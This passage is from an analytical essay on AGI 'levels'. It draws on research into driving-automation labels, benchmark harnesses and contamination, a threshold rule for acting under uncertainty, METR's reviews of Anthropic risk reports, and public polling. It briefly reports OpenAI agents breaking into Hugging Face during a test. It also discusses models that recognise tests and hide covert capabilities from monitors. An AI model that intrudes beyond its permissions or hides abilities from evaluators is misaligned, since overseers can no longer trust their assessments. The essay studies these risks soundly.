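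Professionals also get the levels wrong. Streetsblog SF's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), an opinion piece, argues that most discussions of the levels get the definitions at least somewhat wrong. Its examples include a chart from SAE itself that oversimplified Level 3 and that researchers then used as a source for a survey of drivers' knowledge.

Even if people knew a system's level, they could still misunderstand what it can do. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* collects surveys about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. In one US survey, only 17% of respondents correctly answered questions about how it works. In a more recent study, 47% of owners had false beliefs about it, such as that it has no trouble with curvy roads or stationary vehicles. An owner could know that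 the feature was Level 1 and still not know that it might fail to stop for a parked truck. AI systems have many more abilities than cruise control, so a single level leaves out even more of their weaknesses.

### How product names affect belief

Most car buyers see a product name long before they see an SAE level. *What's in a name* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 US drivers. Each driver heard the names of two out of five driver-assistance systems, all at Level 2, and said which behaviours would be safe while each system was operating. For every behaviour, the share of drivers who called it safe was highest for the name "Autopilot".

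InsideEVs' *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot* reports that 48% of drivers asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. The share was a third for Nissan's ProPilot Assist and 27% for Cadillac's Super Cruise. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap with Autopilot on, about twice the share for the other systems.

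The names even misled people about hands-free driving. According to the road-safety company eDriving, Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel, because it used a camera to check that they were looking ahead. Yet fewer people thought hands-free driving was safe with Super Cruise than with Autopilot.

The participants did not hear the brands or any description of the systems, so the survey measured the effect of the names alone. Telling people that all five systems were Level 2 might have reduced the differences.

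The AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) gives stronger evidence, from an experiment with real driving. Researchers recruited 90 drivers from the Washington, D.C. area who had never used a Level 2 system and trained them all to use the same one. Half were told it was called "AutonoDrive", and their training emphasised its abilities and convenience. The other half were told it was called "DriveAssist", and their training emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions of the training were accurate and included all the important safety information.

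The AutonoDrive group was significantly more likely to believe that the car could detect hazards such as a construction worker standing in the road, although the training materials had explicitly said it could not. On a 31-mile highway drive, these drivers also kept their hands off the wheel for longer and were more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly switched off. Many of the differences in belief persisted after the drive, and some grew.

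The AAA Foundation experiment changed the name and the emphasis together, so it cannot show how much the name alone mattered. But it shows that an accurate description may fail to correct a misleading impression. If the same is true of AI, people who read that a model is "Emerging AGI" may remember "AGI" and forget "Emerging", even if the article explains the scale.

### What regulators did about the names

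Regulators in several countries eventually restricted what carmakers could call these systems. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that the department decided in December 2025 that "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. Tesla had used the terms in marketing since May 2021 for cars that could not drive themselves. A judge had recommended suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days, but the department gave the company time to change its wording. ClickOrlando's *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) reports that the department dropped the threat in February 2026, after Tesla added the word "supervised" to Full Self-Driving and stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing.

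Europe went further. When Dutch regulators approved the system in April 2026, they stated that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving" (Claims Journal, *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators*, 2026). By October, Tesla was calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, though it kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States. Germany had called the old name misleading (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026). Britain is reserving the words "self-driving" and "autonomous" for vehicles that have passed an authorisation process, and the law firm Pinsent Masons advises businesses to review their marketing before January 2027.

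China came closest to the policy that supporters of levels would want. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the government banned "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" from advertisements for driver assistance in April 2025, after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car. According to the car site Carscoops, Chinese rules also require brands to state the system's SAE level. A standard code is harder to misread than "smart driving", but carmakers had already been using the codes to exaggerate, so the rule also depends on penalties. China's Ministry of Public Security has warned that misleading advertisements could bring fines of five to ten times what the company spent on the advertising.

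Regulators in California, the Netherlands and Britain relied on a yes-or-no distinction between cars that drive themselves and cars that only assist the driver. This suggests that yes-or-no labels are not the only cause of the confusion. Such a label can work if it has a clear definition and someone with the authority to enforce it, but "AGI" has neither.

The evidence on timing is also mixed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites driving levels as an example of how a scale can "anchor regulation and industry practice". Regulators benefit from a shared vocabulary, and an advertisement is easier to judge when a standard specifies that a Level 2 car needs constant supervision. But having a scale did not lead to quick enforcement in California, where the decision came four and a half years after Tesla's advertisements began.

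### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Driving automation levels specify what the person in the car is responsible for. At Level 2 the person has to watch the road, and at Level 4 they do not, as long as the car stays within its stated conditions. AGI levels rank a system's abilities against people's without specifying who is responsible for what. A hospital told that its software is "Expert AGI" would still have to decide whether a doctor should check the results.

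Driving levels do not rank skill, either. A Level 4 shuttle limited to one quiet route might be far less capable than a Level 2 car that can drive on most highways. Morris and colleagues classify even a Level 5 car as narrow AI, though at one of their top two levels of performance. Their separate scale of autonomy is closer to SAE's, because it describes how people and AI share the work.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* comes closer still, with five levels of autonomy that describe the user's role. At the first level, the user directs everything the AI agent does. At the fourth, the agent contacts the user only for approval in specified risky situations. Higher levels require stricter controls. A user who knows an agent's level has some idea of what they have to do, as a driver does.

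The difference makes the driving evidence less relevant to AGI levels, but it does little to help the case for them. Drivers misunderstood a scale that covers one familiar activity and includes instructions for them, so a scale that covers all mental work and includes no instructions for its readers will probably be harder to understand.

### Objections to levels, and the replies

Morris and colleagues expect progress between levels to be uneven, although numbering the levels suggests that every system climbs them one step at a time. They also warn that the order in which a system gains skills could matter for safety. For example, a system that became very good at chemical engineering before it became good at ethical reasoning might be dangerous. Defenders of the framework can fairly point to these caveats, but two systems that acquired those skills in opposite orders could have the same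 level, and people who saw only the number would not know which was which.

A related objection is that a single level hides how uneven a system's abilities are, as with the system in the previous section that could receive three different grades. Morris and colleagues recommend that each model's documentation list its levels for different abilities, and Burnell and colleagues would publish a full profile instead of a level. Either would give specialists what they need. The public may not read that far, and if six levels of driving automation already confuse drivers, ten scores could confuse people more. A sensible compromise would be to require anyone who publishes a level to name the system's worst abilities beside it.

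Companies can also grade themselves generously. The usual answer is to have outsiders check the result, as Burnell and colleagues propose and as Britain will do before a car can be sold as self-driving. This would help, but it would improve a yes-or-no label just as much.

Tests can also become targets. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defining AGI by benchmarks encourages "hill climbing", in which developers build systems that beat the tests without necessarily being useful. Morris and colleagues want new tasks, and Burnell and colleagues propose held-out ones. Both should prevent memorisation, but a company can still train its model on thousands of similar puzzles. Companies now compete for the top score even on ARC-AGI, which was supposed to measure skill at unfamiliar problems.

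Using a test as a target is not always harmful. When AI systems learned to solve the ARC-AGI-3 games, they gained an ability that people have and machines had lacked. A target does harm when scores improve faster than the ability they are meant to measure. Evaluators can check for this by comparing scores with results on real work. Without this check, a grading scheme would increasingly reward preparation for the test.

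### Whether AGI should be the goal at all

Some critics think that better definitions of AGI cannot solve the problem. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the concept makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They describe six traps:

- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same word for different goals and assume that they agree.
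- **Supercharging bad science:** vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute.
- **Presuming value-neutrality:** researchers present social and political choices as purely technical ones.
- **Goal lottery:** luck or incentives determine the goal, as when a company defines AGI by economic value.
- **Generality debt:** developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
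- **Normalized exclusion:** affected communities and experts from other fields have little say.

They want researchers to state specific goals, pursue several at once and involve more people in choosing them.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that Levels of AGI arguably reduces the illusion of consensus by separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. They also think a standard like the one for cars could make its values explicit if each level addressed specific risks. But they believe "intelligence" and "generality" have such strong cultural associations that even a careful definition will encourage hype. Interested parties can then project hopes or fears onto AGI to support their demands for money and power.

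The main reply is that a scale can measure systems without making its top level a goal. Companies will pursue AGI whatever academics decide, so the public needs some way to judge their claims. This is a good reason to keep measuring, but it doesn't answer the point about associations. The AutonoDrive experiment suggests that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right to worry, since drivers overestimated the car even when they had accurate information. One solution would be to keep the levels but remove "AGI" from their names, since "Level 1" makes a less exciting headline than "Emerging AGI".

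### Whether AGI is a milestone

Kapoor and Narayanan raise a different objection, that AGI is the wrong kind of thing to announce. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which gave the Manhattan Project a clear milestone because nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded and its use had immediate effects. They argue that no particular threshold of ability stands out for AGI, and that its economic effects will take decades, while companies develop products, retrain staff and reorganise their work. A declaration of AGI would therefore not help businesses or governments decide what to do.

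Their explanation is that people care about AGI for its effects but have to define it by the properties of a system. Those effects depend heavily on the conditions in which the system is used. For instance, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people. They similarly distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which people give it by deciding what it may do.

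If this argument is right, moving up a level, such as from Competent to Expert, would be no more of a milestone than reaching AGI, because both describe how a system performs in a test.

One good reply is that some capability thresholds do call for action. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra led the company to restrict who could use Astra's hacking abilities, without waiting for decades of economic change. Kapoor and Narayanan allow for something similar when they call for early warning of AI that improves itself, which they say definitions of AGI don't capture. Their argument is therefore much stronger against general levels than against thresholds for specific dangers.

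The second is that people do not fully control how much power a system has. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face gained access that nobody had meant to give them. But some protections were off during that test, so the incident also supports the view that the environment's design matters.

Kapoor and Narayanan also overstated the point when they wrote that a declaration would have no implications for businesses. At the time, OpenAI could have used one to end some of Microsoft's rights. The companies have since removed that trigger, so the claim is more accurate now than it was in 2025.

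### An experiment that would settle the matter

The studies of drivers are only indirect evidence about AI. Morris and colleagues used the levels of driving automation as an analogy and did not test their own levels on readers. A direct test would be fairly simple to run.

Researchers would choose one AI system with uneven abilities and measure how often it succeeds at, say, 20 everyday tasks. They would then randomly assign people to read one of five short announcements about it:

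1. The system is AGI.
2. The system is "Competent AGI", Level 2 of 5.
3. The system is at Level 2 of 5, with no mention of AGI.
4. The system has a certain profile, which a chart of ten scores displays.
5. The system does certain tasks reliably and fails at others, which the announcement names.

Everyone would estimate how often the system succeeds at each task, including tasks the announcement did not mention, and say whether a person should check the results. Comparing the first two groups would show whether levels improve on the yes-or-no label. Comparing the second and third would show how much harm the word "AGI" does, and comparing the last three would show whether a single level is worse than more detailed information.

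The researchers would need to measure error both overall and on individual tasks. Suppose the system succeeds 95% of the time on 16 of the tasks and 10% of the time on the other four, for an average of 78%. A reader who guessed 78% for every task would be right overall, because the overestimates and underestimates cancel out. But their guesses would be off by an average of about 27 percentage points per task, and by 68 points on the four tasks the system does badly. A level could easily have this effect, giving people an accurate overall impression but no idea where the system fails.

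About 400 people per group would be enough to detect a fairly small difference between two groups (a fifth of a standard deviation). The whole experiment would therefore need about 2,000 people, roughly as many as in Teoh's study. The researchers should let participants use the system and then question them again, since drivers' false beliefs persisted after a real drive.

A second version, for officials, would test the claim about better-timed rules. Each official would read about several systems in one of the five formats and decide which ones need outside testing before release. A panel with the full test results would judge the same systems, and the researchers would compare the two sets of decisions to count how many dangerous systems the officials missed and how many harmless ones they held back.

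## What happens when a system's level is misread

Over-reading a system, or judging its level to be higher than it is, can lead an official to hold back a harmless system. Under-reading, or judging the level to be lower than it is, can lead an official to let a dangerous system through untested. The level may be a grade on a general scale or a threshold for one ability, such as OpenAI's Critical rating for hacking. Burnell and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that people often underestimate or overhype today's AI tools. Guarding against one error usually makes the other more likely, so it matters which would do more harm.

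### The costs of over-reading

People who overestimate a system may rely on it too early. One example is the San Francisco shop that lost money under an AI's management. The same mistake at a hospital or a pensions office would be more serious, and most of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

Overestimating a system's level can also lead to unnecessary precautions. Clear cases are hard to find because, when nothing goes wrong, nobody can tell whether the safeguards worked or weren't needed. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra, which used extra computing power and could interrupt legitimate work, may be an example. If Irregular's tests, which produced no successful attack on a fully hardened target, reflect the model's abilities better than the two successful attacks in OpenAI's own laboratory, some of that monitoring was unnecessary.

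A developer or news outlet that overstates a system's level can also lose credibility. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the scores came from different test set-ups and admits that the site had published the same comparison. In the same set-up, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

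OpenAI also changed five figures in its launch post, which Emily Forlini of Fortune found by comparing archived copies. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% within hours and later back to 4.2%. A competitor's score on FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, and some of the edits made its competitors look better. But Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Readers who see a company repeatedly revise its figures have reason to doubt later ones, even if they are correct.

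### The costs of under-reading

When a developer underestimates a system's level, safeguards can come late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test with some protections removed, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. Congress was also late, since *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) advised senators on how to anticipate such incidents only after this one had happened.

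Anthropic may also have underestimated its own models. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two, and called exceeding two "plausible". METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to the private figures, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

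The difference between 1.97 and 2 is unimportant, and the measurement was far too rough to detect it. METR's best estimate for October was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Because the estimate is so uncertain, a company that waits for a reading clearly above 2 will probably get its early warning later than it should.

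Underestimating a system's level also leaves institutions unprepared, including those whose job is to measure AI. In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities because it did not have enough hard tasks ready. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success. By November the problem was more general, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

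Governments that review AI once a year will have the same problem. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators continuously, such as the length of the tasks an AI agent can finish alone and its scores on privately held tests. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models in November, almost four months after the date it covered.

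### How the test set-up changes the score

In March 2026, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system learns unfamiliar games. Frontier models then scored under 1%. By September, Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models. Someone who compared only the first and last of these scores would attribute the entire rise to the model, but part of it came from the harness, the software around the model.

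OpenAI had explained how this works five weeks before the launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company's researchers asked why Sol, which had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics, could hardly play a simple puzzle game. They found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

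OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning and had the model summarise long records instead of losing them. Sol's score on the public practice games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

| Model | Games | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Official test | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official test | 7.8% | – |
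| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public practice games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Official test | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The Next Web's headline, which credits the harness and not the model, is only half right. Sol scored 38.3% with a similar set-up, so the harness alone could not have produced Astra's score. The comparison is rough because Sol played different games, but Astra also scored much higher than Sol in the standard set-up.

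The amount of reasoning that testers allow also affects the score, and its effect depends on the harness. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level, including "none". In the standard set-up, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, with the lowest at "low" rather than "none". A tester who used only the standard set-up at low effort would have concluded that Astra played badly.

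The right score to use depends on the question. The standard set-up treats every company's model alike, so it suits comparisons between them. The adapter is closer to what customers get, because OpenAI uses the same two features in its own products and any developer can turn them on. A safety team should start from the higher score, since an attacker will not be limited to a neutral harness. But 99.9% does not show that Astra was far ahead of its competitors. Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level, according to The Next Web.

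Weak elicitation leads people to underestimate a system's level, and generous elicitation can lead them to overestimate it if they credit the model with work its tools did. In another harness, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, and Astra built a maze solver and a program to predict patrol movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its software because the human testers had no such tools.

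### Contaminated and unrepresentative tests

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. The model can then score well by remembering them, which leads people to overestimate its ability. OpenAI suspected that the public hacking test on which Astra got a perfect score was contaminated. Astra scored only 39% on newer flaws. Those flaws may also have been harder, so contamination may not explain the whole difference, but anyone who had seen only the public test result would have greatly overestimated the model.

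Sarma and colleagues report that researchers have documented contamination in many widely used tests, and that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between models within two years of release. Keeping the questions secret helps but may not be enough. Chollet and colleagues concluded from the 2025 results that frontier models reasoned well only where their training had covered the relevant knowledge, which created new forms of contamination. Sarma and colleagues suggest replacing questions monthly or generating them during the test.

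Even a clean test can mislead if its tasks don't resemble the work people care about. METR's best-known graph shows how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time it takes a person. In 2025 METR also rated its tasks for "messiness", the features that make real work harder than a tidy exercise. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the main result. Newer models would probably do much better, but the warning still applies to METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled, because that estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

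Unrepresentative tests can also make a system's level look lower than it is. Sol scored only 7.8% on puzzle games but could solve open problems in mathematics. By contrast, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the same set-up, but it only equalled the model it replaced on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. People could therefore expect a major advance from Astra or none at all, depending on which result they saw.

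People's impressions of their own work are also an unreliable guide to a system's level. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster, while METR estimated that the models were improving only about twice as fast. Both numbers can be right, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

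### Crediting one system with another's results

The AGI Society declined to credit Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof because a stronger internal model had produced it. Other cases are harder to spot because the two systems have the same name. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results that came from an unreleased internal version, and Yann LeCun later said that the company had fudged the results. One of OpenAI's revised figures for Sol, 11.5% on a hacking test, came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

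The opposite mistake is to judge a company by the models it has released. Its employees may have been using a stronger model for months, and may already be using it to help build the next one. Brinsa notes that one of the most useful dates in METR's work on Anthropic was the day each model became available to most of the staff. Outsiders who follow only product launches would date the company's progress too late.

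Companies could prevent much of this confusion by publishing the exact model version, reasoning level and tools beside every score. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that test results often shift for innocent reasons in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies should have to say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

### A rule for deciding when to act

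Better testing reduces these errors but cannot eliminate them, so somebody has to decide what to do while unsure of a system's level. A standard rule for such decisions uses three quantities. Let Co be the loss from acting as if a system has reached a level when it has not, Cu the loss from failing to act when it has, and p the probability that it has reached the level.

Acting is a mistake only if the system falls short, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × Co. Not acting is a mistake only if the system has reached the level, so its expected cost is p × Cu. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × Cu is greater than (1 − p) × Co, which rearranges to:

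p > Co ÷ (Co + Cu)

A developer can fail to add safeguards to a dangerous system or add them to a harmless one. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the developer should add safeguards when the chance that the system is dangerous is above 50%. If failing to add them is nine times as harmful, the threshold drops to 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, so a system that is probably harmless can still warrant safeguards.

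The probability required to treat a system as having reached a given level depends on the decision being made. Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let the system work without a doctor, and wrongly trusting it would be nine times as harmful as wrongly keeping the doctor. The hospital would then need at least a 90% chance that the system has reached the level. A 50% chance would be too low for that, but high enough to make releasing the system without safeguards too risky. A single announcement that AGI has or has not arrived therefore cannot guide both decisions.

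### A worked example

A hypothetical developer wants to know whether a new model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. Before any testing, experience with similar models suggests a 20% chance that it can. The developer's test gives a false positive for 10% of models that lack the ability. It initially detects 80% of models that have the ability, but only 50% with weaker elicitation. The two kinds of error are weighted 1 and 9, and the test comes back negative.

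| Out of 1,000 such models | Test catches 80% | Test catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Have the ability, and the test misses it | 40 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Lack the ability, and the test is negative | 720 of 800 | 720 of 800 |
| Chance that a model with a negative result has the ability | 40 ÷ 760 = 5.3% | 100 ÷ 820 = 12.2% |
| Decision with a 10% bar | Release without extra safeguards | Add safeguards |

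Both columns have the same model, costs and test result, and differ only in the quality of the elicitation. The decision changes once the test catches fewer than 60% of dangerous models. A fall from 80% to 50% is plausible, because two settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the practice games. Outsiders have had similar doubts about real assessments. In March 2026, METR questioned how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was.

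A developer that doesn't notice the test's weakness would do worse than one with no test. Without a test, adding safeguards to all 1,000 models would lead to a loss of 800 units, one for each harmless model. Trusting the good test would lead to a loss of 440, with 360 from the 40 dangerous models it misses and 80 from its false alarms. Trusting the weak test as if it were the good one would lead to a loss of 980.

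Positive results depend less on the quality of the test. The chance that the model has the ability is 67% after a positive result on the good test and 56% after one on the weak test, both far above the bar. A developer can therefore act on a positive result without much argument about elicitation, but should ask how hard the testers tried before relying on a negative one. Repeating the test helps only if the second attempt can catch what the first one missed. Two negative results from independent weak tests would reduce the chance to about 7%, but two teams with the same poor harness could miss the same models, which would leave the chance near 12%.

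### Objections to putting numbers on the costs

The losses in the example are invented, and critics can reasonably say that estimates of real ones would be too. Nobody knows how much harm an unprecedented catastrophe would do, and many people refuse on principle to weigh deaths against a delayed product. Sarma and colleagues note that people who accept the same forecast can still reach different conclusions, as a government official and a venture capitalist might if they weigh security and innovation differently.

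The rule does not require an exact ratio between the harm of failing to act and the harm of acting wrongly. In the example, the quality of the test affects the decision only if this ratio is between 7.2 and 18. After either negative result, the developer should release the model if the ratio is below that range and add safeguards if it is above. People who cannot agree on an exact ratio might still agree on whether it is above or below 18.

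A more serious difficulty is that the developer bears the loss from a delay, while strangers bear most of the damage from an attack. If the developer expects to suffer only a ninth of that damage itself, it will count the two losses as equal and set the bar at 50%. It could then follow the rule and still release a model that the public would want held back. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set the values for these losses, or at least for the developer to publish them.

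The rule also fails when the possible harm is extreme. If someone counts human extinction as a million times worse than a delay, the threshold falls to about one in a million. No realistic test could bring a model below that, so every capable model would require the strictest treatment and testing would be pointless. The rule works better for limited measures, such as restricting access for a month, than for a choice between unlimited development and a permanent ban.

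The probabilities are also uncertain. Sarma and colleagues say that AI forecasting lacks a record of past predictions to check new ones against. If the initial chance in the example were 10% instead of 20%, it would fall to 5.8% after even the weak test, and the developer would release the model. Sarma and colleagues also object that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would change the outcome. The simple rule assumes that safeguards always work. If they prevented only half the damage, the bar would rise from 10% to about 18%, and the 12.2% in the example would no longer justify them.

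Sarma and colleagues would rather planners prepare for any scenario that is plausible, has serious consequences and is difficult to handle, without first agreeing on its probability. That is sensible for contingency plans, which take fairly few resources to make. But a company with a finished model has to release it or hold it back, and either choice implies a view about the downsides of each. If the company writes its numbers down, other people can see that view and dispute it.

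### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much can depend on reading a system's level correctly. It argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. The first of the argument's eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without being noticed. Others are that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that Anthropic's monitoring and other protections would probably limit the damage if it occurred.

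In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or how Anthropic had trained the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

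If all three protections were reliable, the risk might still be low even if Anthropic were wrong about one of them. But METR had real confidence only in the limits on the models' capability. If Anthropic had underestimated that capability, the main reason for calling the risk low would have disappeared. The models might still have behaved well, so the risk would not necessarily have been high, but nobody would have had good evidence that it was low.

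Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. More frequent test recognition would make covert capabilities harder to rule out, because a model that knows it is being tested could hide an ability. Testers would then have to overcome the model's efforts to hide the ability as well as their own mistakes in eliciting it.

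The capabilities were also hard to measure. In June, METR's hardest software tasks had failed to establish the upper limit of Mythos 5, one of the main models in the report. Those tasks measured research and engineering rather than covert action, so they don't contradict the October conclusion. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's own best task-based tests of automated research had stopped distinguishing between models, and the company was less confident than before in its "low" rating for that risk. The same blog post mentions that Anthropic had overlooked a gap in one of its safety filters for 11 months, which supports METR's reluctance to depend on safeguards.

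METR had found a similar pattern in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the claim, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. That evidence included a small staff survey whose summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement instead on later tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and on the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Both reviews therefore relied on what the models could not yet do, which has to be checked again for every stronger model.

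Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, but readers saw less of the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Governments and competitors can read METR's verdict on how capable Anthropic's models are, but they cannot reproduce most of the reasoning behind it.

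## How the public, officials and investors respond to an announcement

Most people who hear that AGI has arrived cannot examine the evidence themselves, so they judge the claim by who made it, how the news reported it and what they already thought about AI. Nobody appears to have measured how Brockman's and Huang's statements affected public opinion, policy or share prices. Polls, experiments with wording and research on false alarms offer indirect evidence, and much of the rest is conjecture.

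### What people believed before Astra

Many Americans already thought that AI could think at least as well as the average person. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* reports a survey of 1,110 US adult citizens from July 2026, about six weeks before Astra's launch. Asked whether AI can think better or worse than the average person, 33% said better, 25% said about the same and 29% said worse. If AGI means a machine that thinks as well as a typical human, 58% of respondents thought it existed before Brockman said so.

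On factual questions, 44% of respondents thought AI was better than people and 18% thought it was worse. On questions that require creativity, 25% thought it was better and 37% thought it was worse. People who used AI a lot rated it higher on both kinds of question.

The term "AGI" seems to mean little to the public. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes a 2023 survey in which US adults expected the first AGI within two years but the first "human-level AI" within five. Researchers often use the two terms for the same thing. Respondents also expected superintelligence in five years, no later than human-level AI. These answers are hard to reconcile unless many people were guessing at what the terms meant. Their forecast put AGI in 2025, before the September 2026 announcement.

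Other AI jargon is also unfamiliar to many Americans. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans in April 2026 and found that 34% knew what "LLM" (large language model) stands for and 48% were unsure. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026) found that people most often thought of chatbots when they thought of AI, but 8% thought first of robots or science fiction. These people might picture something very different from Astra if they heard that AGI had arrived.

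#### Whom people trust

Pollsters do not appear to have asked whom people would trust to say that AGI is here, but they have asked similar questions. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists, though one in five respondents trusted nobody.

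The respondents also said who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. But the companies came first among people who scored lowest on a quiz about what AI can already do. If these people are also more inclined to believe companies' claims, they may be the most willing to accept a declaration of AGI, despite being the least able to judge it.

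Americans are also suspicious of the companies' motives. In a May 2026 poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026), 78% said that AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power. But 71% said the companies wanted to make scientific and medical advances, so many respondents believed both. Most respondents, 67%, also doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately.

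### Polls after the launch

Several polls published in the five weeks after Astra's launch found widespread worry about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans feared AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

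In October, the Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Concern existed in both parties but was more common among Democrats. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

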